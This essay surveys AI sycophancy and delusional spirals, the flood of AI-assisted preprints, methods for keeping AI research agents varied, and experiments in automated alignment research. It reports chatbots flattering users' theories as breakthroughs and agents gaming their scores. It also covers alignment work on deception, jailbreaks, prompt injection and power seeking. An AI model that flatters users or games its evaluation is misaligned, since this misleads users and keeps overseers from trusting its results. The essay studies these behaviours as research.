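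Real conversations can be worse than this, because the user's confidence grows as they go on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of AI use, describes chats in which users claimed to have solved famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis or quantum gravity. The AI called their work genius or a breakthrough in roughly 15 to 60 exchanges per conversation, and users who had begun uncertain became sure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages. The logs came from conversations that had gone wrong, so they do not show how often this happens to ordinary users.

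*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how agreement can mislead even a careful person. In its experiment, 557 people tried to guess a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, then received another example.

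Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged. But that example fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't show which is right. When the chatbot gave random even numbers regardless of the guess, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent did with an unmodified chatbot, about the same as with one instructed to confirm their guesses (8.4 per cent). The unmodified chatbot also made people more confident. Batista and Griffiths prove that a perfectly rational person would make the same mistake if they assumed that the examples were unrelated to their guess. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with another formal model.

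A five-minute number game is much simpler than a physics theory, but it has the same structure as a crank theory, in which confirmations accumulate from tests that could not have failed.

### Advice for people with a breakthrough

In September 2025 a member of the forum LessWrong wrote a guide for people in this position. eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, lists warning signs, including a long conversation with a chatbot that confirms the breakthrough, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the field, and words such as "fractal", "quantum" and "coherence". The guide then recommends three steps:

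1. Give a written summary to a leading AI model that has no memory of the project. Ask for a critical analysis without saying whose work it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
2. State a specific hypothesis, publicly record what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence, and politely ask for feedback.

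The second step is by far the strongest, because it requires whoever proposed the idea to run the first real test. The warning signs are weaker evidence, because nearly all the successful fringe theories that Gradowski studied came from outsiders, who would often have had no earlier publications in the field.

Several commenters thought the second step was too narrow. Charlie Steiner objected that people also do science when they build equipment, fit curves to observations, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the old one. Another commenter cited Darwin, whose theory was useful at once because it explained so many known facts. A third recalled that physicists at first said Richard Feynman's diagrams were not real science. A claim can also pass the test without being useful to scientists. For example, the claim that a classroom contains 20 people is new and easy to check.

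eggsyntax accepted much of this but did not want to add an exception, because the people who had been fooled would assume that it applied to them. Many of the rejected posts that prompted the guide had more basic faults, such as adding together quantities with different units. This is a fair defence of the guide as a first filter, though it would be a poor rule for a funder, who can afford to look more closely at an unusual case.

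False alarms also hurt people. One commenter recognised their own project in the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". The experts they wrote to never replied, so they decided to submit the work to peer review, where someone would be obliged to read it. We don't know whether the idea was any good, but authors who can't get an informal check have a reason to send their work to reviewers instead.

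The first step gave mixed results when commenters tried it. One submitted a self-described "crank-flavored" essay arguing that ageing is largely a defence against cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it as masterful, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty and criticised it for ignoring contrary evidence. Those models are now old, but Bao and colleagues found in 2026 that AI judges still agreed only weakly with scientists.

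In *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026), a former physicist who blogs as 4gravitons suggests another test, whether the author knows who could check the idea. Anyone who reads the papers in a field can name a few people who work on the same problem. Readers who send their AI-assisted discoveries to a blogger who has left physics probably haven't read those papers. An outsider can gain this knowledge, unlike a publication record, by reading.

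The use of AI is already becoming a less reliable sign of a crank theory. In 2025, someone who said that a chatbot had helped them prove the Riemann hypothesis was almost certainly mistaken. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude did prove it. According to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, a computer had checked all of the roughly 17 million lines of the proof. The two claims sound much the same, but only the later one came with a proof that a computer could check.

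### More papers and untested ideas

AI has also increased the number of claims that other people have to check. arXiv, the website where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that these submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

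Contaldi (2026) found that mathematics submissions, excluding papers also listed under computer science, rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. The growth followed the release of AI models that can work alone for long periods, and it was largest in fields where people can do all their research at a desk. About two-thirds of the increase in mathematics came from a larger number of authors. None of this shows that the extra papers are bad, because submission counts don't measure quality.

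References to papers that do not exist are better evidence of carelessness. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that they were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. Even so, the moderators let through an estimated 78.8 per cent of invented references.

arXiv has responded with two quite different rules. In July 2026, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, risk a year's suspension. This is strict about evidence and neutral about hypotheses, since a moderator can look up a reference without judging the theory. In October arXiv also limited everyone to two new submissions a month, which treats a careful third paper the same as a careless one. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators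 have. The limit did not stop the growth, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), which counted 42,000 new papers in October.

Many ideas never become papers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. In it, 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall also cautions that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

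The survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog. Codreanu told Gamble that many seemed worth considering (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so the backlog may contain fewer long shots than its size suggests.

The problem is much smaller where a check is easy and certain. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof, one pass is practically enough, although someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. By contrast, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative.

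Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example that falls between the two. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two, and Google's Co-Scientist system suggested three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of the AI's drugs blocked the scarring, but neither of Peltz's helped. Cell tests are a good way to screen five candidates, but showing that a drug helps patients requires clinical trials.

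### Liberal about ideas, strict about evidence

A sensible rule is to let people try a wide range of hypotheses but be strict about what counts as evidence. This follows Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it. Under this rule, Becquerel could still have tested Poincaré's guess, but physicists would have rejected N-rays as soon as Blondlot's team reported a spectrum without the prism.

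The stomach ulcer case shows that researchers have to be strict about refutations too. If one study that found no bacteria helped put researchers off looking for decades, they accepted a negative result too easily. Strict tests also reject some true ideas. In the example of 1,000 long shots, the two tests reject almost four of the ten true ones, so researchers should reconsider a rejected idea if someone finds a better method.

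How far the liberal half of the rule extends depends on the resources a test needs and who provides them. In mathematics it can cover almost any idea, but in medicine it mostly means allowing early tests that need few resources. If the people who propose an idea run those tests themselves, they take up less of everyone else's time.

The rule is hardest to apply where no decisive test exists. Huxiu reports that researchers have used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to develop new proposals about quantum gravity that neither an experiment nor a computer can check. Under the rule, the researchers may keep working on the proposals, but nobody should accept them yet. A funder can still ask whether the work produces mathematics that other people can check and use. In 1877, people could check Tait's table for mistakes with a piece of string, even though nobody could test whether atoms were knotted rings of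 ether.

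## How should an AI research system be set between conformity and long shots?

Someone who runs 100 AI research agents can assign some of them to a program that most experts reject. In the earlier example of two programs, the best split of 100 researchers put 29 on the one with only a 10 per cent chance of being viable. Suppose 29 agents work on such a program, and each has a 5 per cent chance of success if it is viable. If the program is viable and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77 per cent. If the 29 agents have only three distinct ideas between them, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent.

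The rival program is viable only one time in ten, so the 29 agents working on it add 7.7 percentage points to the overall chance of success if they are independent, and 1.4 points if they share three ideas. Taking them off the favourite lowers that chance by 1.8 points, so with only three ideas, the fleet would do slightly better if all 100 agents worked on the favourite.

Agents on the favourite probably have overlapping ideas too. If they have ten distinct ideas between them, whether there are 71 agents or 100, moving 29 to the rival loses nothing. An eleventh idea for the favourite, however, would add 2.7 points, almost twice as much as three ideas for the rival. The number of agents on an unorthodox program therefore matters less than how many different things they try. A developer can influence this variety through the model, the search procedure around it, and the rules for sharing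 results and computing time among agents.

### Temperature and prompts

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and drawing one at random. Before the draw, the software adjusts these probabilities using a setting called temperature, *T*. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If three words have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 70, 22 and 7 per cent.

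Raising a model's temperature is easy, but much of the added randomness changes only the wording, because a model can express one idea in many ways. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that a higher temperature did not close the gap in variety between GPT-4o's product ideas and people's. It can also make the ideas worse. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, had a model propose drug molecules, which a program then scored. At a higher temperature, the average score of the ten best molecules fell from 0.66 to 0.59 for one target protein and from 0.82 to 0.70 for another. For chemistry hypotheses from GPT-4o, *MAIL* (2026) reports that moderate temperatures balanced novelty and specificity well.

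Another simple method, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers at once, with a probability for each. A model that gives the same answer in ten separate conversations has to produce alternatives when it writes a list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method increases variety in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times. But asking for probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once without probabilities, or slightly worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 84 per cent with probabilities and 90 per cent without.

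Prompts can also give each run a different starting point. Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness products each, and ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions with the same request. They sorted the ideas by type of fitness, psychological need and form of product, and counted the different combinations. People produced 208 combinations and GPT-4o produced 89. When GPT-4o was told to play a different creative fitness entrepreneur in each session, its total rose to 164. With ordinary characters picked at random, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it reached 208.

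But the ordinary characters made each session more repetitive. Deng and colleagues reduced the repetition by asking the model to write short titles first, revise them to differ more from each other, and only then expand them. Sessions that combined this method with ordinary characters produced more varied ideas than people did.

Newer models may need this help more. In groups of ten, the first ideas from GPT-5.6-sol covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. It is less clear that characters would help with science. A character based on a retired politician might approach enzyme chemistry very differently from a chemist but produce nothing useful. A research agent probably needs a different starting point within the subject, such as another body of literature or another assumption about the mechanism.

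### Training that rewards variety

Developers often train a model by rewarding it for proposals that work, which can make it settle on a few reliable ones. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turned a model's ideas into code, ran the experiments, and used the results as a reward. Training improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. This kind of training may therefore bring no benefit to a search where only the best result counts.

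A more accurate verifier can make the convergence worse. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the history of code changes to propose improvements to recommender systems, which choose what to show a user, and used a second model, the verifier, to predict which proposals would work. The most common family of methods made up 49 per cent of the first model's ideas when the verifier picked the better of two proposals 55 per cent of the time, and 62.5 per cent when it did so 83 per cent of the time.

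The convergence was easy to miss because measures of variety in wording changed by only 2 to 8 per cent during training, while measures of variety in methods changed by 18 to 29 per cent.

Their remedy corrects for the advantage that some families of proposals have. Suppose three proposals that change a model's training objective score 10, 9 and 8, and one proposal that represents users' different interests scores 7. If changes to the objective usually score well, the method might take 2 points off every proposal in that family except the best. The scores become 10, 7, 6 and 7. Training still rewards the best idea most, but it now rewards the lone alternative as much as the second-best change to the objective.

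In a commercial recommender system, at least one of three proposals worked 83 per cent of the time with this correction, against 79 per cent without it and 49 per cent for human experts. The success rate for single proposals barely changed, from 68 to 69 per cent. These gains are small, but the added variety did not lower quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a stronger result, that rewarding diversity and quality together produced better answers than rewarding quality alone, including in competition mathematics.

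Developers can also intervene earlier, during pretraining. Springer, Advani and colleagues added descriptions of content to the pretraining documents in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. The finished model can pick one of these descriptions at random and write something to match. Its answers lost one-sixth as much diversity as those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

Only people who can train the model have these options. Correcting for families of methods also requires a person or another AI model to define the families. A new kind of idea may be put in an old family, where the correction treats it as one more variation.

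### Archives, islands and when to widen the search

Many AI research systems search by a kind of evolution. A model writes variations on earlier ideas, a program scores them, and the system keeps the best for the next round. If it keeps only the highest-scoring ideas, they may soon all descend from a single earlier idea.

Quality-diversity methods avoid this by keeping an archive of the best idea of each kind. An idea with a mediocre score survives if it is the best of its kind, and later versions of it may eventually outscore the overall best. Island methods instead run several populations of ideas side by side and occasionally move ideas between them. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, uses islands. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, combines islands with an archive, according to *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026).

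Islands help only if they exchange ideas at a suitable rate. Wang and colleagues tested this on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Each design could test 1,000 programs.

| Design | Best total of radii | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two populations, frequent exchange | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two populations, no exchange | 2.411 | 0.76 |
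| Two populations, controlled exchange | 2.546 | 0.78 |

With frequent exchange, the two populations became nearly identical. Without any exchange they stayed different, but neither could use what the other had found.

In the controlled design, one population selects strictly and the other tolerates weaker ideas. The system proposes swapping an idea from each, and always accepts if the tolerant population's idea is better. If that idea is worse by *d*, the system accepts with probability e^(−kd), where *k* depends on how different the two populations' standards are. This probability is 37 per cent when *kd* is 1 and 5 per cent when *kd* is 3. Good discoveries therefore move quickly into the strict population, while the strict population's best ideas seldom move into the tolerant one and crowd out its unusual ideas.

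In the search for drug molecules, the same method kept about 90 distinct candidates, while the standard approach kept about 50. The average score of the ten best candidates improved for one protein but not for the other. Wang and colleagues note that the main drawback is fewer tests for each population when the total number of tests is fixed.

Exploring more widely does not always help. Zou, Lam and colleagues compared six AI research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, giving each the same model and 100 experiments per run. A simple agent that kept any change that helped scored 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 scored by the best agent, which used an elaborate branching search. The simple agent did well when many small changes helped and got stuck when few did. A seventh agent, which started out simple and branched only when it stopped improving, beat the other six.

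The variety of an agent's solutions did not predict its results across these runs. However, an earlier version of the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), had found that agents with more varied solutions tended to do better when they used the same model. Neither finding is very secure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that the gaps between the leading agents are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

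Si and colleagues used the opposite schedule. Their evolutionary search devoted half of its ideas to exploration at first and gradually reduced that share. Within ten rounds, it raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, just above the 68.8 per cent achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On another task, it cut the time to train a language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The search did better than independent sampling with the same number of ideas.

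A fixed schedule is a guess about when exploration will stop being useful. A system can instead decide this from its results, as the seventh agent did. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps several rival hypotheses and chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most. Suppose one hypothesis is that an enzyme speeds up towards a ceiling as its raw material becomes more concentrated, and the other is that too much raw material slows it down. With plausible numbers, the predicted speeds are 9.09 and 9.08 at a concentration of 1, but 91 and 48 at a concentration of 100, so the system would test at 100.

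Once one hypothesis holds up well enough, the system switches to refining it. Kabra and colleagues found that this way of choosing experiments needed between a fifth and a half as much data as the strongest competing methods. They used small, older models and simulated experiments without measurement error, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a real laboratory.

### Ten thousand agents and a mayor

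A designer can also change how agents get computing time without changing the models. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a community of about ten thousand agents with institutions modelled on those of human science. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, which keep their identities and records from one project to the next. A principal investigator that wins a grant directs a group of about a hundred agents.

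Each principal investigator has a role. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend results that already look promising, and skeptics propose replications and attempts at refutation. A separate risk-tolerance setting determines how far an agent will stray from its laboratory's purpose. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget but does not assign tasks. Any principal investigator can decline to apply if it writes an argument against doing the work.

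Three AI judges then score each proposal independently. One considers whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it needs, and the third whether the proposal is a bold bet worth taking. On about 150 proposals, the first two judges' average scores were within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, while the boldness judge's were about twelve points lower. Asaria and colleagues suggest that either bold proposals are scarce or the boldness judge is too harsh.

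The twelve-point gap alone does not show that the panel is biased for or against long shots. If the panel averages its three scores, a judge that scores every proposal twelve points lower reduces every average by four and leaves the ranking unchanged. The boldness judge affects funding only when it ranks proposals differently from the others. For example, a proposal that the boldness judge scores 40 and the other two score 80 would lose to one that all three score 70. Telling an AI judge to value boldness may also not be enough. Asimov Press argues that AI systems have little basis for judging a new idea except its consistency with existing science.

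Two other rules are meant to protect variety. The agents present their results at occasional conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead. If the judges can see applicants' reputations, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding line, so that early winners don't keep winning on reputation alone.

The mayor began by asking for better ways to do the first and largest stage of training a language model, without suggesting a method. The laboratories converged on building a large model out of a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that this method reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing, but others that tested a central claim behind it did not all agree. The mayor's later calls followed the laboratories' papers and narrowed the topic further. So mavericks and a risk setting did not prevent the community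 from concentrating on one approach, although the disagreement suggests that independent checking was working.

It is hard to say whether the institutions helped, because Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared them with a central planner or an unorganised group of agents at equal computing cost. They do cite a smaller experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

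The institutions also create problems. Agents can write proposals with almost no effort, and one small call attracted nearly a hundred. Sharing equipment can undermine independence. One agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work, and cited the results.

### Asking agents to question their assumptions

Station, a smaller community of AI agents, encourages heterodox work more directly, by cutting each newcomer off from the other agents' results for its first 20 rounds. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, run six agents at a time, using models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers in a shared archive.

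Every 50 rounds, each agent in Station must review its work using a prompt drawn at random from a set of eleven. One prompt is to list up to three technical assumptions that everyone relies on without question, then challenge at least one by experiment. Station also has a Supervisor, an agent that holds the others to their chosen directions for at least 60 rounds and rejects nearly all requests to switch sooner.

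To test Station, Du and Chung took research questions from three published papers, withheld the findings, and measured how many of those findings the agents rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7 per cent on average, while the other systems recovered between 14.4 and 20.6 per cent. On one of the three tasks, removing the Supervisor and all the reviews reduced Station's score from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent.

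This does not show that challenging assumptions helped, because nobody removed only that prompt. If all eleven prompts were equally likely, it would have appeared in only about eight of the 92 reviews that Du and Chung analysed. After 71.7 per cent of the reviews, the agents deepened or checked the direction they were already following. Their projects also lasted an average of 67 rounds with the Supervisor and reviews, compared with 55.5 without them.

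The benefit therefore seems to come more from persistence than from unorthodox beliefs. Berger kept measuring because he believed in psychic energy, whereas Station's agents keep going because a rule requires it. This is some evidence that a research system can be as persistent as a believer without holding a false belief, though 60 rounds of computer experiments are much easier to sustain than Berger's two decades of measurements.

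The test was also poorly suited to detecting useful unorthodox ideas. It gave credit only for findings that human researchers had already published, so an agent that rejected a shared assumption and discovered something else would have scored nothing. Du and Chung did ask an author of one of the papers to rate 24 proposals that went beyond it. The author gave 18 of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5 because they focused too much on minor details.

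Even without the Supervisor and reviews, Station scored three times as high as the best other system on that task. Most of its lead must have come from something else, such as the mixture of models, the shared archive or the agents' freedom to choose their own directions. Du and Chung did not test these separately.

### When a fleet should take more risk

None of this evidence points to a single correct share of long shots, but the earlier inequality can show which way the share should move. It needs two additions, since a test can be wrong and acting on a false result can do harm. Let *s* be the chance that the test passes a true idea, *q* the chance that it passes a false one, and *H* the harm from accepting a false idea. A long shot is then worth trying if

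psV + b > w + t + (1 − p)qH.

Suppose a true idea is worth 1,000, the agents' work costs almost nothing, each test costs 2, and there are no by-products. As in the earlier example of 1,000 long shots, the test passes 80 per cent of true ideas and 5 per cent of false ones. This is the lowest probability of truth at which an idea is worth testing:

| Harm from one accepted false idea | One test | Test and independent repeat |
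|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.87% | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 0.72% |

If mistakes are harmless, the fleet can try ideas with as little as a 0.25 per cent chance of being true. Doubling the cost of a test would double that threshold to 0.5 per cent. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the fleet should only try ideas with more than about a 6 per cent chance, unless it repeats every positive result.

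A fleet that writes formal proofs can therefore pursue very unlikely ideas, since *q* is almost zero. A fleet that recommends treatments should be much more cautious about what it accepts, though it can still test unlikely ideas with a cheap laboratory screen. If the check is unreliable, improving it should come before adding more long shots.

The fleet's owner also has to know how crowded the main line is. One way to find out is to add ten agents to it and count the distinct ideas they contribute. If they contribute several, the main line is still the best place for them. If they contribute none, the owner can give them different models, literature or starting assumptions, and move agents to a rival program if that fails. The opening example suggests trying to get new ideas for the main line first, because a new idea is worth more to a likely program than to an unlikely one.

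These conditions change during a project, so the setting should change with them. A fleet can work mainly on small improvements while they keep coming and widen its search when they stop. An owner can also test different settings. Asimov Press suggests running parallel populations of agents under different research conditions, which is impossible with human institutions. An owner could give two copies of a fleet the same budget, assign 5 per cent of the agents to long shots in one and 30 per cent in the other, and compare the results.

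### What a personal assistant should do

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes an AI scientific assistant, which works under close human direction, from autonomous AI scientists, thousands of which could work on one problem. This difference affects who bears the risk of a long shot. An owner who backs 50 independent long shots, each with a 2 per cent chance of success, will probably see at least one succeed, whereas a doctoral student who spends three years on one of them will almost certainly fail.

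An assistant should therefore tell its user the odds, the likely cost, and the cheapest test that could rule the idea out. It should not quietly steer some of its users towards long shots for the good of science. Those users would be taking a risk for everyone else's benefit, like the exploring doctors in Zollman's model, but without having chosen to.

Giving every user the same safe suggestion can also narrow a whole field. An assistant can reduce this problem by offering a conventional project next to an unorthodox one and stating how likely each is to succeed. A student may have a good reason to choose the long shot, such as being able to test it in only a week.

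The odds an assistant gives should describe how likely an answer is to be true. In verbalized sampling, the probabilities describe how likely the model is to give each answer, so a common mistake in the training data could have a high probability even though it is very unlikely to be true. Because small chances are so hard to estimate, an assistant should usually give a range and explain where it comes from.

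Agents in a fleet need to be just as honest about the odds. A maverick's role should affect what it works on but not its estimate of the chances, as in Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it. If mavericks exaggerate their chances to win computing time, the owner will put the wrong value of *p* into the inequality and fund too many of them.

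## What does this mean for automating alignment research?

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two experiments in which teams of AI agents worked on alignment problems. In the spring experiment, agents with different starting directions did much better than agents with none. In the August experiment, varied ideas had no visible benefit. Both papers call the agents automated alignment researchers, or AARs.

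### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak "teacher" model trains a stronger "student" model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026), the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The student had to learn to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred from only the teacher's imperfect guesses.

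The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) / (ceiling − teacher's result).

The ceiling is how well the student does after training on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a method that brings the student to 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods instead of just tuning known ones, and could check their scores as often as they liked.

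Each of the nine agents began with a vague direction, such as trying tools for examining a model's internal workings or considering giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine got no directions, and most of its agents were soon using the same few methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.7.

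More detailed directions made the results worse. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible didn't work. Agents with a vague direction could drop a bad idea after the first poor result, but agents that had committed to one wasted computing time on it.

The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Ignoring those expectations was cheap, at about $2,000 per agent. Wen and colleagues wonder whether a team of agents needs good research taste or just diversity. But they don't say how many of the unpromising directions failed, so we can't work out how much the researchers' judgment was worth. The historical anecdotes also leave out how many unpromising programs failed.

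The results carried over unevenly to other problems. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up worked on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect they applied it too crudely. One failed attempt is weak evidence about the other methods, but nobody has yet shown that any of them helps a production model.

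### Ten failures with known remedies

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour, receive a score and share the result. Before they started, four other agents had surveyed the published research.

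In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, each score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, and also helped on benchmarks that the agents had never seen.

The agents did this without exploring very widely. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each problem into families and found that variety stayed flat or fell slightly during a run while scores kept rising. They conclude that breadth did not correlate with progress. But their analysis compares earlier and later stages of the same runs, so it can't show whether a team with more varied ideas would have done better.

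Their experiments with human ideas are a better test. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the researchers had chosen, though the researchers had one attempt at each idea and the agents had about 150 per problem. Then 30 new runs that each started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

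Chen and colleagues also varied how many human ideas a team received. On jailbreaks, seven teams got no human idea, seven got one idea to share, and seven got a different idea for each of their five agents. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error. If we convert the published measure of variety into an effective number of method families, teams with five ideas began with about 3.7 and teams with one began with about 2.8. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all three kinds of team were down to about 1.3. So the experiment shows that a varied start didn't help, but it provides little evidence about a search that stays varied.

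In both experiments some agents tried to game the scores, so the researchers had to check where the gains came from.

### Why variety helped only once

Nobody has tested why the two results differ, so any explanation has to be inferred from the study designs. Most likely, the August problems already had good remedies. If a literature survey turns up a technique that works, a team loses little by having everyone improve it. Wen and colleagues gave their agents code for some earlier methods, but the best of these had reached only 0.23, so the agents had more to gain from trying other approaches.

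The kind of guidance also differed. Wen and colleagues gave vague directions, while Chen and colleagues gave complete proposals. The two experiments roughly agree on complete proposals, since ready-made ideas hurt in one and made no difference in the other.

The agents' starting points may also have influenced them less in August. Chen and colleagues' agents began every attempt in a fresh session by reading a leaderboard, and they could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. Sharing results can't be the whole explanation, because the spring agents also shared results, and those given directions stayed varied.

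The spring result is also less secure than it looks. Nine agents that share their findings are closer to one trial than to nine, and Wen and colleagues report only one such team with directions and one without. By contrast, Chen and colleagues compared two groups of 30 runs. To settle the question, someone could give several August-style teams vague directions and require each agent to stick to its own direction for a day or two.

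A smaller test in August comes closer to measuring whether unorthodox methods are useful. Chen and colleagues reran two problems with a rule that agents could train a model only if an AI judge found the method surprising enough. On power seeking, in which a model tries to gain advantages that it doesn't need, the surprising method matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and was much safer in simulated conversations. On sycophancy, the surprising method did better on the benchmarks but worse in the conversations. With one run of each, chance could explain both results. But they do show that models with similar benchmark scores can behave very differently.

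The choice of benchmarks mattered a lot. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, and received scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12 per cent on a third. The agents would not have discovered that they were improving the wrong thing by trying more varied ideas.

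### Mistakes in the right direction

Alignment researchers were arguing about the value of varied approaches before AI agents could do any alignment research. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), Adam Shimi, then at the start-up Conjecture, wrote that he wouldn't bet on any existing proposal for aligning AI but still thought the field was making progress. In his view, big problems usually get solved by many people whose ideas are each partly right. He borrowed the phrase "good mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied a friend's gift for "making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction".

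One of Shimi's examples is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of how to make a model report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Shimi disagreed with how its proposers had stated the problem and with every solution so far, but thought the attempts had taught people a lot about why it was hard. Alignment researchers also liked to ask whom they would most want ten copies of. Shimi criticised this question because ten copies of anyone would miss the same evidence. The question was hypothetical in 2022, but a developer can now run ten copies of an AI researcher by default.

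Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, agreed that the field needed a variety of approaches but doubted that individuals should aim for variety. He replied that many great ideas once looked like garbage, but "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too". He thought that people who pushed for variety directly might give up careful thinking too early and produce a lot of wacky proposals.

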